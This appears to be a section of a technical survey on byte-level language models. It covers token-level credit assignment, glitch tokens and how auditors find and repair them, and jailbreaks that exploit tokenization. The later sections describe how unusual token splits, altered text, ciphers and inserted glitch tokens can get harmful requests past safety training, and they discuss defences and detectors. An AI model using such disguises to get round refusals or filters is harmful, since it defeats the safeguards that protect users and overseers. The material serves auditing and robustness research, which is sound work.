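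*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) lets each token's credit change during DPO training. A small network computes each token's weight from the size of its implicit reward and the reference model's entropy, since implicit rewards are less reliable where the reference model is uncertain. The weights average 1 within each answer. Only about a third of the tokens in the top 20% by weight early in training were still there at the end. On Llama 3 8B, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6%, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

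On bytes, both inputs would be close to zero for most letters. Because the weights have to average 1, the few remaining letters could get very large weights. Patches or words would suit this method better, and the change is simple because the implicit rewards of the bytes in each patch or word can be summed.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question whether such fine-grained credit is useful. People judge claims, refusals and tone, which usually take a sentence or more to express. When one noisy score covers the whole answer, dividing it too finely can amplify the noise. Their method estimates each sentence's effect on the reward by replacing the sentence with variants. It then divides the reward among the sentences, and each sentence's share among its tokens. In a byte-level model, the sentence stage would work unchanged, and the second stage could divide credit among words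 instead of tokens. If Chen and colleagues are right, assigning credit to single bytes would be worse than assigning it to tokens.

Larger units are also attractive for agents that use tools over many turns, because there are fewer of them to credit. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Assigning credit to each turn would take an average of about 64 decisions, whatever units the model writes in.

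### Patch boundaries as actions

In some patch models, the policy also chooses where patches end. Each of Bolmo's outputs is a byte $y_i$ together with a mark $b_i$ for whether the patch ends there, so a policy update would use the probability of both:

$$\log \pi(y, b \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi(y_i, b_i \mid x, y_{<i}, b_{<i})$$

If answers with shorter patches happened to score well, training would make short patches more likely. The global model runs once per patch, so a reward meant for the text could also change the amount of computation. A KL penalty on the combined outputs would limit this drift.

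Developers would also have to save the boundary marks with the text. If the training software received only the text, it would have to predict the boundaries again and might place some differently. Subword models have the same problem when software retokenizes their answers. Dong and Qin found that retokenizing changed up to 5.2% of answers, but at most 0.08% of tokens.

BLT sets boundaries with an entropy rule, and HAT sets them with word rules. Both kinds of rule lie outside the policy, so rewards can affect the boundaries only by changing the text the model writes. H-Net computes boundaries inside the model but doesn't sample them, so a policy update has no boundary probabilities to raise or lower. Training can still move the boundaries by changing the encoder.

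Two groups have trained boundaries directly by reinforcement. In *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026) trained a text model with 147 million parameters that places boundaries at random according to learned probabilities. The reward at each byte is the improvement over a simple prediction made before the global model runs:

$$R_i = \log p(x_i) - \log p^{\text{early}}(x_i), \qquad G_i = \sum_{j \ge 0} 0.99^{\,j} R_{i+j+1}$$

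A boundary becomes more likely if $G_i$, the discounted total of later rewards, is above the batch average. Discounting reduces the noise from distant text. The model learned to place boundaries mostly at spaces and similar characters, without any rules about words. It reached 1.297 bits per byte on web text, compared with 1.386 for H-Net's method and 1.299 for boundaries copied from a BPE tokenizer.

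In *Dynamic Tokenization via Reinforcement Patching*, Wu, Ankireddy and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on time series, such as electricity and traffic data. They sampled several sets of boundaries for each series and rewarded those that gave better forecasts than the others.

Both studies rewarded accurate predictions, not answers that people preferred, but they met a problem that would also affect preference training. More patches mean more computation, so a policy with no limit can improve its score by starting a new patch everywhere. Dauncey and Wattenhofer use a penalty to steer the model towards an average of five bytes per patch, while Wu and colleagues merge any patches beyond a fixed number. A fixed limit seems safer for preference training, because a large enough reward could outweigh a penalty.

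### How developers have post-trained byte-level models

Aleph Alpha first trained its HAT models on about two million example answers, including sets on safety and harmless behaviour. It then trained the 7B and 8B models, but not the 70B one, with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. The company doesn't specify in its report whether it measures that length in words or bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of words would make the ratios about five times smaller unless $\beta$ rose to match.

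The results were mixed. On MT-Bench, the converted 8B model won 71% of comparisons with Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B in English, but it solved fewer school maths problems (64.7% against 71.0%). The report's "safety" category contains one test, WinoGender, which checks whether gender stereotypes affect a model's reading of pronouns. The scores are in percent:

| Model | Before post-training | After example answers | After DPO |
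|---|---|---|---|
| HAT 8B, converted from Llama | 62.1 | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| HAT 7B, trained from scratch | 65.3 | not given | 59.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, a subword model built on Llama | 62.8 | 53.7 | 55.4 |

The HAT models got worse on WinoGender, but Tülu, which started from the same Llama model as HAT 8B, declined by about as much, so bytes are probably not the cause. Meta's chat model scored 64.2%, slightly higher than the base model. WinoGender doesn't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests or resists jailbreaks, so these scores are weak evidence about safety in general.

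Bolmo's developers took a cheaper route and didn't post-train the byte-level model at all. They used a version of Olmo 3 that already had reinforcement learning for following instructions. For each layer of the global model, they added the difference that this training had made:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Bolmo}} + (\theta_{\text{Olmo, post-trained}} - \theta_{\text{Olmo}})$$

This raised Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the post-trained Olmo. The new model therefore has the effects of reinforcement learning on tokens without any reinforcement learning on bytes.

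Bolmo's encoder and decoder have no counterparts in Olmo, so the method leaves them unchanged, and it can fail if they are not compatible with the changed layers between them. Minixhofer and colleagues tested for this compatibility in a range of post-trained subword models by restoring the input and output matrices from before post-training. Many models were almost unaffected, but others had a clearly higher loss. Larger models tended to do better, and the Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning hardly changed.

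These failures occurred in subword models, not in Bolmo, but they show that the transfer isn't guaranteed to work. IFEval doesn't measure refusals either. Developers who moved safety training to a byte-level model this way would have to repeat the safety tests on the new model.

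## Glitch tokens and what could take their place

Glitch tokens, the barely trained tokens that can make a model behave erratically, exist largely because developers often build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another. A byte-level model has no such tokens. It may have other weak spots, but auditors can't look for them by searching the vocabulary, because the model doesn't have one.

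### How a token misses its training

BPE adds a token when a string is frequent in the tokenizer's sample, and a single document can repeat a string often enough for that. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for code, to single files. One file repeated a string of placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another, which listed solutions to a word game by dialect, was the source of the token "Ostschwizertütsch".

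Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. The algorithm had to build "TheNitrome" before it could build "TheNitromeFan", a username in GPT-2's vocabulary. The fragment keeps its own token even if it almost never occurs without "Fan".

Missing training affects a token's two vectors differently. The input vector normally changes only when the token is in the text. Otherwise it stays at its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at every step. The output vector $w_i$ changes at every position of every text. In simple gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, one step is

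$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $h$ is the final vector, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that token was correct and 0 otherwise. If a token is never correct, every step subtracts a little of $h$. Untrained tokens therefore all drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average final vector.

If this account is right, models with a borrowed tokenizer should have more glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo checked about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each of these models:

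| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

GPT-NeoX has the fewest, and its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

The best-known glitch token is "SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), Cooper and Watkins reported a set of tokens that caused a new kind of failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many of them made GPT-3 give varying answers at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token.

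In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to repeat tokens, spell them and count their characters. They found 7,895 tokens that made a model fail, out of 182,517 entries across three vocabularies. The failures included misspellings, random characters and unrelated answers. Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model, correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome but wrote about curry when the researchers deleted the space in "The Nitrome".

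Newer models still have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests.

### Searching the vocabulary

Land and Bartolo's method has three steps:

1. It turns each token into text and tokenizes that text again. Tokens that don't come back with the same number are unreachable from ordinary text, so the method sets them aside. It also sets aside incomplete tokens, which contain only part of a character.
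2. It ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look. If the model has separate input and output matrices, the sign is a short input vector. If the two share one matrix, the method averages the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, $u_{\text{ref}}$, and looks for vectors that point the same way, which have a small cosine distance:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

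3. It tests the most suspicious 2% with three prompts that should make the model repeat the token. A glitch token is one whose probability stays below 1% in all three.

Testing every token in OLMo v1.7 this way found 191 glitch tokens, and testing only the top 2% found 175 of them. Across models, the method typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens.

A search that sets aside incomplete tokens can miss some failures. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Jang and colleagues on pairs of incomplete tokens that together form valid text. These pairs can cause failures like those of glitch tokens, and a search that tests tokens one at a time would miss them.

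Li and colleagues based their tool, GlitchHunter, on the observation that glitch tokens cluster together. It links each token's input vector to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting graph into clusters and tests 5% of the tokens in each. It keeps the clusters with many failures and repeats the process on them until the set stops shrinking. This method needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token.

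Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search by gradient instead. When a model has to repeat a glitch token, its prediction tends to have high entropy. GlitchMiner measures this entropy $H$ for one token $t_0$ and uses the gradient to estimate it for the 32 tokens with the nearest input vectors:

$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0)^\top (e_t - e_{t_0})$$

Here $e_t$ is the input vector of token $t$. GlitchMiner tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. The first 1,000 tokens it tested included an average of 612 glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 554 for Land and Bartolo's ranking and 41 for GlitchHunter. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, Land and Bartolo's ranking found more, with 664 to GlitchMiner's 568.

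### Splitting a bad token differently

When Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", a glitch token, it described a game about building forts. When they put a space in the middle of the word, the model correctly described a library of icons. Since the model can handle the pieces, one possible repair is to split the glitch token into them.

The obvious way to fix a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 41% of glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens went up. For example, the tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule that creates "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces that the model handles badly.

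GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer and the model alone and replaces bad token numbers after tokenization. For each glitch token, it looks for other ways to spell the same bytes with normal tokens, ranks these splits with a quick estimate and runs fuller tests on the best eight. A split has to pass three basic checks on repeating, spelling and counting. GlitchPatch then scores it on 12 further prompts:

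$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{broken}}}{N_{\text{passed before}}} - 0.02\,\frac{\text{added tokens}}{8}$$

Suppose the original token passed three of the 12 prompts. A split that fixes six others, breaks none and adds one token scores about 0.50. If it also broke one of the three, its score would fall to −0.17, below the 0.05 minimum, and GlitchPatch would reject it. The winning split must also pass four separate prompts before it goes into a table of replacements.

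On ten models, this repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.7% for the best method that changes the model internally. The share of the vocabulary that failed at least one test fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. These rates aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because they count only tokens that the model almost never repeats, while here a glitch token is any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of. No normal token got worse, since the method never replaces one. Unsafe answers to the harmful requests fell from 23.4% to 6.1%. The table fits only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after further training.

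In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens could not be split any other way, because they were already single bytes or other short units. Every text symbol in a flat byte model is a single byte, so if a string causes trouble, software has no other way to present the same bytes.

### The few bytes that stay untrained

Few vectors in a 256-row byte embedding table are undertrained, because nearly every byte value occurs often in ordinary text.

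The clearest exceptions are the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8. C0 and C1 (in hexadecimal) would begin two-byte versions of characters that already fit in one byte, and F5 to FF would begin characters beyond the end of Unicode's range. Land and Bartolo found that these bytes are a common source of untrained tokens in subword models. They should also be untrained in a byte-level model, unless its training data include damaged text or other kinds of files. These values can reach the model only if the software passes it raw bytes without checking that they are valid UTF-8.

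Some valid first bytes are also very rare. F1 and F2 begin only characters that Unicode has not yet assigned, and F4 is used only for private characters. People can still type or paste such characters, and they occur on some web pages. Developers can overlook these bytes. StarCoder2's vocabulary, for example, has no entry for F1, so its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker.

Auditors can test all 256 values in minutes. The 13 unused bytes can serve as the reference for untrained vectors in Land and Bartolo's formula.

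Models converted from subword models need an extra check, because their byte vectors may start out poorly trained. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3.8-27B into a flat byte model by deleting every merged token and keeping the byte tokens. The original model never used those byte tokens for 99.4% of Chinese characters. Before further training, the converted model's loss on Chinese was 3.02 bits per byte. Training reduced it to 0.74, slightly below the original model's 0.78, although the test text resembled the converted model's training data. Deleting the merged tokens also removed the vectors of any glitch tokens among them.

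### Bad vectors outside the byte table

Some byte-level models have other tables that could still contain undertrained vectors. The risks described here are inferred from the models' designs, not from tests with glitch inputs.

At the last byte of "TheNitrome", the Byte Latent Transformer looks up six strings in its hash tables, from "ome" to "eNitrome". The rows for "ome" and "rome" should be well trained because both strings are common. "eNitrome" is rare, so its row may have had little training, or may have been trained on an unrelated string that shares the row. Either way, the damage should be limited because the model averages this row with the other five and the byte's own vector. A string would have to hit several bad rows at once to cause serious trouble, but anyone with the model's weights could search for one that does.

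The hash tables are finite, so auditors could check every row. But a suspicious row doesn't show which strings lead to it. The developers could find out by running their training text through the hash functions and counting how often each row comes up. Outsiders could only try strings of their own.

Bolmo keeps Olmo 3's old input vectors, including those of any glitch tokens, and at every byte it looks up the longest old token that ends there. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it would use the vector for "TheNitrome" at the second "e" in every "TheNitromeFan". The vectors of such fragments would therefore be used more often than in the subword model, but further training would also have more chances to correct them.

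A vector that weight decay has shrunk to almost zero would do little harm, because adding it changes almost nothing. Vectors that received a little misleading training are probably more dangerous. Auditors can test for this by confirming which tokens cause glitches in Olmo 3 and then giving the same strings to Bolmo. If some still cause failures, developers could make the lookup skip those tokens' rows and use the next-longest token, much as GlitchPatch chooses another split.

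### Learning to write whole characters

Byte-level models can also produce output that isn't text. Firestone and colleagues prove that if a vocabulary contains even one token that is invalid UTF-8 by itself, the model can produce invalid output, if only by producing that token alone. All ten model families they surveyed have such tokens. Byte-level models always have them, because 128 of the 256 byte values are invalid alone.

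Valid output can also look broken if software decodes it in pieces. The sign ∀ has three bytes, and decoding the first two without the third gives a replacement character. A monitor that reads a byte-level model's output as it arrives has to wait for the end of each character before decoding it.

Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, studied when a model learns to finish characters. They trained a subword model with 355 million parameters on 80 billion tokens of English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 tokens, so it had to write many characters as bytes. When the model received part of a character without any context, its ability to continue with valid bytes levelled off after about 4.2 billion tokens. Its general prediction ability levelled off after half as many, so a low loss does not guarantee valid output. When the model had a sentence as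 context, it learned to produce valid output before it learned to predict well.

Valid bytes can also form the wrong character. When given context, the model completed the intended character in only 60.3% of cases. Zhang and colleagues saw similar errors in their byte model, which sometimes wrote a geometric shape instead of a multiplication sign. Software that blocks invalid bytes would not catch these errors, because the wrong symbol is also made of valid bytes.

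### Rare strings that no list contains

A byte-level model could also fail on a string whose bytes are all well trained, because its layers have rarely processed that sequence. The only tests of this are indirect, and their results are mixed.

Moon and colleagues' results are partly reassuring. Validity scores for three-byte characters ranged only from 87.8% to 89.4%, even for characters that never appeared in training. But the training text contained only one four-byte character, an emoji of two hearts. When the model received just the first byte of other four-byte characters, it produced the bytes of that emoji in all 43 trials. A rare string made of familiar patterns may therefore be harmless, while an unfamiliar pattern can make the model reproduce the one example it was trained on. However, this was a small subword model, and a byte-level model is trained much more on writing characters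 byte by byte.

Zhang and colleagues tested a byte-level model on a larger scale. They trained it further on only Chinese and English, then tried it on 22 languages without having it write out its reasoning. It copied a sentence perfectly in all 22. When asked to translate a sentence and answer a simple question, it wrote acceptably in only 11, while the original model had no clear failures. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, the byte-level model answered "Hindi". The researchers attribute the failures to the missing training data.

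These failures affected whole languages rather than single strings, but they show a weakness in the usual check for glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo's prompts and GlitchMiner both rely on repetition, and this model could repeat text that it could no longer use properly. Tests for byte-level models should also include questions about what the text means.

Tests of strange strings also need ordinary strings for comparison. When allowed to reason in writing, the same byte model hit the output limit on 43% of tasks that involved deleting a word, compared with 36% for the original model. So if a model hits the limit when given a strange string, that doesn't by itself show that the string was the cause.

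### What auditors lose

Alqahtani and colleagues complained in January 2026 that developers seldom identify under-trained tokens, but a fixed vocabulary at least lets developers do so. Tang and colleagues tested all 248,320 entries in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary with three questions each, about 745,000 prompts in total. No comparable test is possible for byte strings because there are too many of them. There are about 209 billion strings of just eight lowercase English letters, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" has 17 letters.

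Auditors could still check every item on some smaller lists, such as Unicode's assigned characters. There are more than 150,000 of these, fewer than the tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar copying test on 12,126 Chinese characters. Their byte model made one error in two passes and the original model made three, but the byte model had studied the same list in training, and software that blocks invalid bytes was probably on. Auditors could also test glitch tokens from existing vocabularies and strings that are rare in the model's training text. They could look for more strings with a gradient search like GlitchMiner's, changing one byte at a time. These methods can find bad inputs but can't show that none remain.

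A vocabulary also gives outsiders clues about training data. Land and Bartolo found tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that apparently came from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses such clues to test whether a particular dataset was in the tokenizer's training text, and finds that rare tokens provide most of the evidence. A model trained on bytes from the start offers no such clues, which protects the people whose text is in the data but makes it harder for auditors to find out what the developers used.

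## Jailbreaks that exploit how text is split

Glitch tokens cause trouble because their vectors are badly trained. Well-trained tokens can also cause trouble if they spell a familiar text in an unfamiliar way. Some jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safety training, exploit this by keeping the meaning of a harmful request but changing the units the model receives. Byte-level models prevent one version of this trick but not the others.

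### Three kinds of disguise

| Disguise | Effect in a subword model | Effect in a byte-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, unusual token split | different tokens | none, the bytes are the same |
| Slightly altered text | often several different tokens | usually a few different bytes |
| Cipher or other encoding | many short tokens in unfamiliar orders | different bytes throughout |

Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way doesn't change its characters. According to *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026), Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck showed in 2025 that such splits can get harmful requests past a model's safety training. Methods that edit or remove particular facts in a trained model could have the same weakness if developers apply and test them only on canonical splits, the ones the tokenizer normally produces.

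People who can only type into a chat service can't choose how their text is split, because the provider's tokenizer produces the canonical split. The risk arises when attackers can send token IDs directly or run the model themselves. A provider that accepts token IDs can remove the risk by converting them back to text and retokenizing it.

This disguise is impossible in a flat byte model because each string has only one byte sequence. A patch model also receives the same bytes for a given string, but it could group those bytes differently if its software accepts patch boundaries from outside, as the public version of BLT-1B does. Developers can prevent this by always computing the boundaries from the text.

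Slightly altering text still changes the input to a model that reads bytes, though the change is smaller than it can be with tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). Without the space, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", so one token contains the end of the first word and the start of the second. In bytes, the only change is the missing space, which is one byte. Strings that look identical on a screen can also have different bytes, for example when a Cyrillic "а" replaces a Latin "a".

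With a cipher or another encoding, the model has to decode the text before it can respond to it. This depends on what the model has learned, and removing the tokenizer does not prevent it. (Glitch tokens and forged control markers can also weaken safeguards, but they work by other means.)

### Why models can answer oddly split requests

A jailbreak of this kind only works if the model can still interpret the request. Chat models mostly can, as the benchmark tests in *Broken Tokens?*, by Zheng and colleagues, have already shown for random splits. Splitting the text into single characters costs them more. The table gives the percentage of normal performance that each model kept:

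| Model | Random finer splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The models that were more accurate on ordinary text also handled unusual splits better. All three still wrote their answers in canonical tokens. Unusual splits improved results on some tasks. When Llama received code one character at a time, it chose the right description 82.9% of the time, up from 68.6%.

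Base models, which have not been trained on instructions, did much worse. The researchers gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 ordinary requests split into single characters. Only 32% of the words in the better model's answers were among the 10,000 most common English words. The answers were full of odd spellings such as "haviin", although some were clearly about the right topic.

The researchers tested versions of the models saved at different stages of training to find out when the ability appears. Much of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers to instructions. They then repeated this stage with a small Llama model, changing one thing at a time. Without changes, the resulting model wrote 79% common words. Removing the markers that separate the instruction from the answer reduced the share to 7%. Keeping the markers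 but replacing the instructions with the first parts of the answers gave 18%. The model therefore needed both real instructions and a clear sign that its answer was a separate turn.

Two further tests suggest why. The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B both repeated oddly split words correctly in more than 90% of cases. But when they had to pick the misspelled word from a pair, one with a real spelling mistake and one spelled correctly but split unusually, both did about as well as guessing. Both models could evidently recognize the word, but treated the odd split like a misspelling. A base model continues a text in the same style, mistakes included, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however badly the question is written.

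### What this suggests about safety training

If this explanation is right, these jailbreaks rely on two very general abilities. The model learns to recognize words in pieces during pretraining, probably helped by misspellings on the web. It then learns to answer from ordinary instruction examples, none of which need to contain an unusual split.

Developers teach models to refuse using a smaller, selected set of examples than in pretraining, normally all in canonical tokens. Steger and colleagues cite a similar argument by Geh and colleagues that pretraining on huge, noisy collections of text makes models fairly tolerant of odd splits, while later training on small, clean datasets leaves gaps. A model could then recognize enough of a request to answer it, while the features that normally trigger a refusal are too weak to do so.

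*Broken Tokens?* didn't include harmful requests, so it doesn't directly test whether refusals carry over to new splits. The 2025 jailbreak result shows that they don't always carry over, but not how often they fail on splits that weren't chosen to bypass them. One reason to expect refusals to carry over as answers do is that models learn both from examples with the same format.

A high average score can also hide rare failures, and an attacker needs only one. Steger and colleagues tested this with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to answer questions about the letters in words. It scored 94.0% on canonical splits, 64.2% on random splits, and 6.1% on splits chosen to make it fail. Questions about letters are probably more sensitive to splits than most tasks are, so the gap may not be as large for refusals.

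The gap may also depend on language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested 27 languages and found large differences in how well models handle unusual splits. It notes that the safety failures had been shown only in English.

### Training on more than one split

One defence is to vary the splits during training. When Steger and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on randomly split questions, its accuracy on the worst-case splits rose from 6.1% to 69.6%. Accuracy on canonical splits stayed between about 94% and 96%, and the model was no slower to use.

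An earlier method, StochasTok, chooses splits by repeatedly cutting a token into two smaller tokens. It can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol", "ution", because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Methods that drew evenly from all the allowed splits protected better against the worst cases.

Putting unusual splits into the prompt takes fewer resources but is less effective. Given ten worked examples, Llama 8B correctly answered about 81% of randomly split letter questions when the examples also had unusual splits, and 70.3% when they had canonical splits.

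All these tests measured whether answers were correct, so nobody yet knows whether the same training would protect refusals. A flat byte model doesn't need this training to handle unusual splits of the same text, but it may still need training on altered text.

### How byte-level models handle altered text

Altıntaş and colleagues' 14 models, which differ only in their tokenizers, provide the most controlled comparison. The researchers asked simple questions in five languages, then altered them with typing errors, missing accents, look-alike characters and similar changes. They measured the relative drop in accuracy:

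$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy on originals} - \text{accuracy on altered versions}}{\text{accuracy on originals}}$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the drop is 0.25. Here are four of the models:

| Tokenizer | Average drop | Noise in languages other than English | Styled Unicode characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Bytes | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| XGLM | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
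| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

The byte-level model did slightly better than the average of 0.24 for all 14. But the best result came from TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with 32,000 tokens that limits how many ways the same word can be split. Consistent splits may therefore provide some of the benefit that people expect from bytes.

Styled characters, such as letters in circles, caused large drops for nearly every model, including the byte-level one. XGLM avoided most of the damage because its software converts these characters to plain ones before tokenizing them. A byte-level model could use the same step, but it could then no longer read or write the styled characters.

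Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, compared an early version of HAT with subword models trained on the same text with the same amount of computation, at sizes up to about 7 billion parameters. They swapped, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of a prompt, or put the whole prompt in capitals. HAT lost less accuracy with every kind of change, and the subword model lost three times as much accuracy as HAT when the prompt was in capitals.

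Code gives a similar picture. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, rewrote programming problems in ways that kept their meaning, such as changing function names or spacing. In the stricter score below, a model has to solve all five altered versions of a problem. The models had 7 billion parameters, and the scores are in percent:

| Model | Original problems | All five altered versions |
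|---|---|---|
| Subword | 32.9 | 14.9 |
| Byte-level | 26.2 | 18.7 |
| Byte-level, trained mostly on tokens | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Byte-level, trained mostly on neurally compressed text | 30.5 | 19.8 |

The ordinary byte-level model scored lower on the original problems but kept about 71% of its score, compared with 45% for the subword model. The last two models did well on the original problems and had most of this robustness. They read plain bytes at inference, although only 10% of their training samples were in that form. The largest difference came from changes in formatting, such as spacing and indentation.

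Converted models did less well. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted Llama and Qwen models into H-Nets and tested them on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a text. Guessing gives 25%, so their robustness score counts only accuracy above that level:

$$\text{robustness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy on altered text} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy on original text} - 0.25}$$

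| Model | Original subword model | Reads bytes, writes tokens | Reads and writes bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.7 | 59.1 | 55.4 |

The converted models had learned to end almost every patch just before a space. Adding spaces between all the letters therefore turned each letter into its own patch, and removing spaces took away the models' usual cues for where to end a patch. When the researchers penalized boundaries at spaces to fix this, the accuracy gap between original and altered text shrank from 19.6 to 14.5 percentage points, but accuracy on the original text fell from 72.9% to 58.5%.

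Reading bytes therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. Among models trained from scratch, those that read bytes had a clear advantage in two of the three comparisons and a small one in the third. The converted models no longer used a tokenizer but kept much of its sensitivity to spaces. Bolmo may have a similar weakness because its patches closely follow Olmo's tokens, though Bao and colleagues didn't test it.

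### Better reading helps both sides

None of these tests included a harmful request. Answering a misspelled science question correctly shows that a model can read the question, but not that it would refuse a misspelled dangerous one. No one appears to have published a direct comparison of how often byte-level and subword models refuse disguised requests.

The chance of a harmful answer depends on two probabilities. If $u$ is the chance that the model can interpret the disguised request, and $r$ is the chance that it then refuses, then

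$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = u\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose a subword model can interpret half of a set of disguised requests and refuses 90% of those, so it answers 5% of the set. If a byte-level model can interpret 90% of the set and refuses at the same rate, it answers 9%. To answer only 5%, it would have to refuse about 94% of the requests it can interpret.

We have reason to expect $r$ to rise. A misspelled word shares most of its bytes with the correct one, so a model that builds its vectors from bytes may give both words similar vectors. A refusal learned from the correct spelling would then be more likely to apply to the misspelling.

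We might also expect $u$ to rise, because byte-level models are usually better at spelling and manipulating characters, the skills needed to undo a simple cipher. *Broken Tokens?* provides some indirect evidence, since a subword model did better on several tasks of this kind when given separate characters. The improvement in refusals may matter more for lightly misspelled text, which most models can already read, but the improvement in decoding could easily matter more for ciphers, and safety training would have to keep up with it.

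Byte-level models may learn more from training on altered text. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models for ten epochs on altered HellaSwag questions. On text with spaces between the letters, the subword model stayed at 46.6% accuracy, while the converted model that reads bytes and writes tokens rose from 48.8% to 56.1%. On text with missing characters, however, the subword model ended slightly ahead, at 59.3% to 58.3%.

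A useful test would give both types of model the same disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. The harmless ones would measure how well each model understands disguised text. Without them, a low rate of harmful answers could mean either that a model refuses harmful requests or that it can't understand them.

### Counting characters per token

Some defences need a tokenizer. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects encoded prompts by dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens. Ordinary text has a high ratio because tokenizers have long tokens for common strings. Encoded text contains few common strings, so it breaks into short tokens and the ratio falls. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts each letter by three places, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters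 per token.

They tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, using the shift cipher, reversed text, digits in place of letters, Base64 and binary code. The filter distinguished encoded prompts from ordinary ones with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy, using thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokenizer. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can check a long prompt piece by piece and find an encoded part.

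These results may be better than a provider would get in practice. Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Encoded prompts also made up most of their test set, but are probably rare in everyday use. If one prompt in 1,000 is encoded and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, 100,000 prompts will contain 100 encoded ones and produce about 500 false alarms. Pasted code and data could cause more. The filter also can't distinguish harmful encoded text from harmless encoded text.

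Detecting encoded text by its low number of characters per token works poorly for Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text can also have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokenizer to recognize such scripts, but they didn't test encoded text in those scripts.

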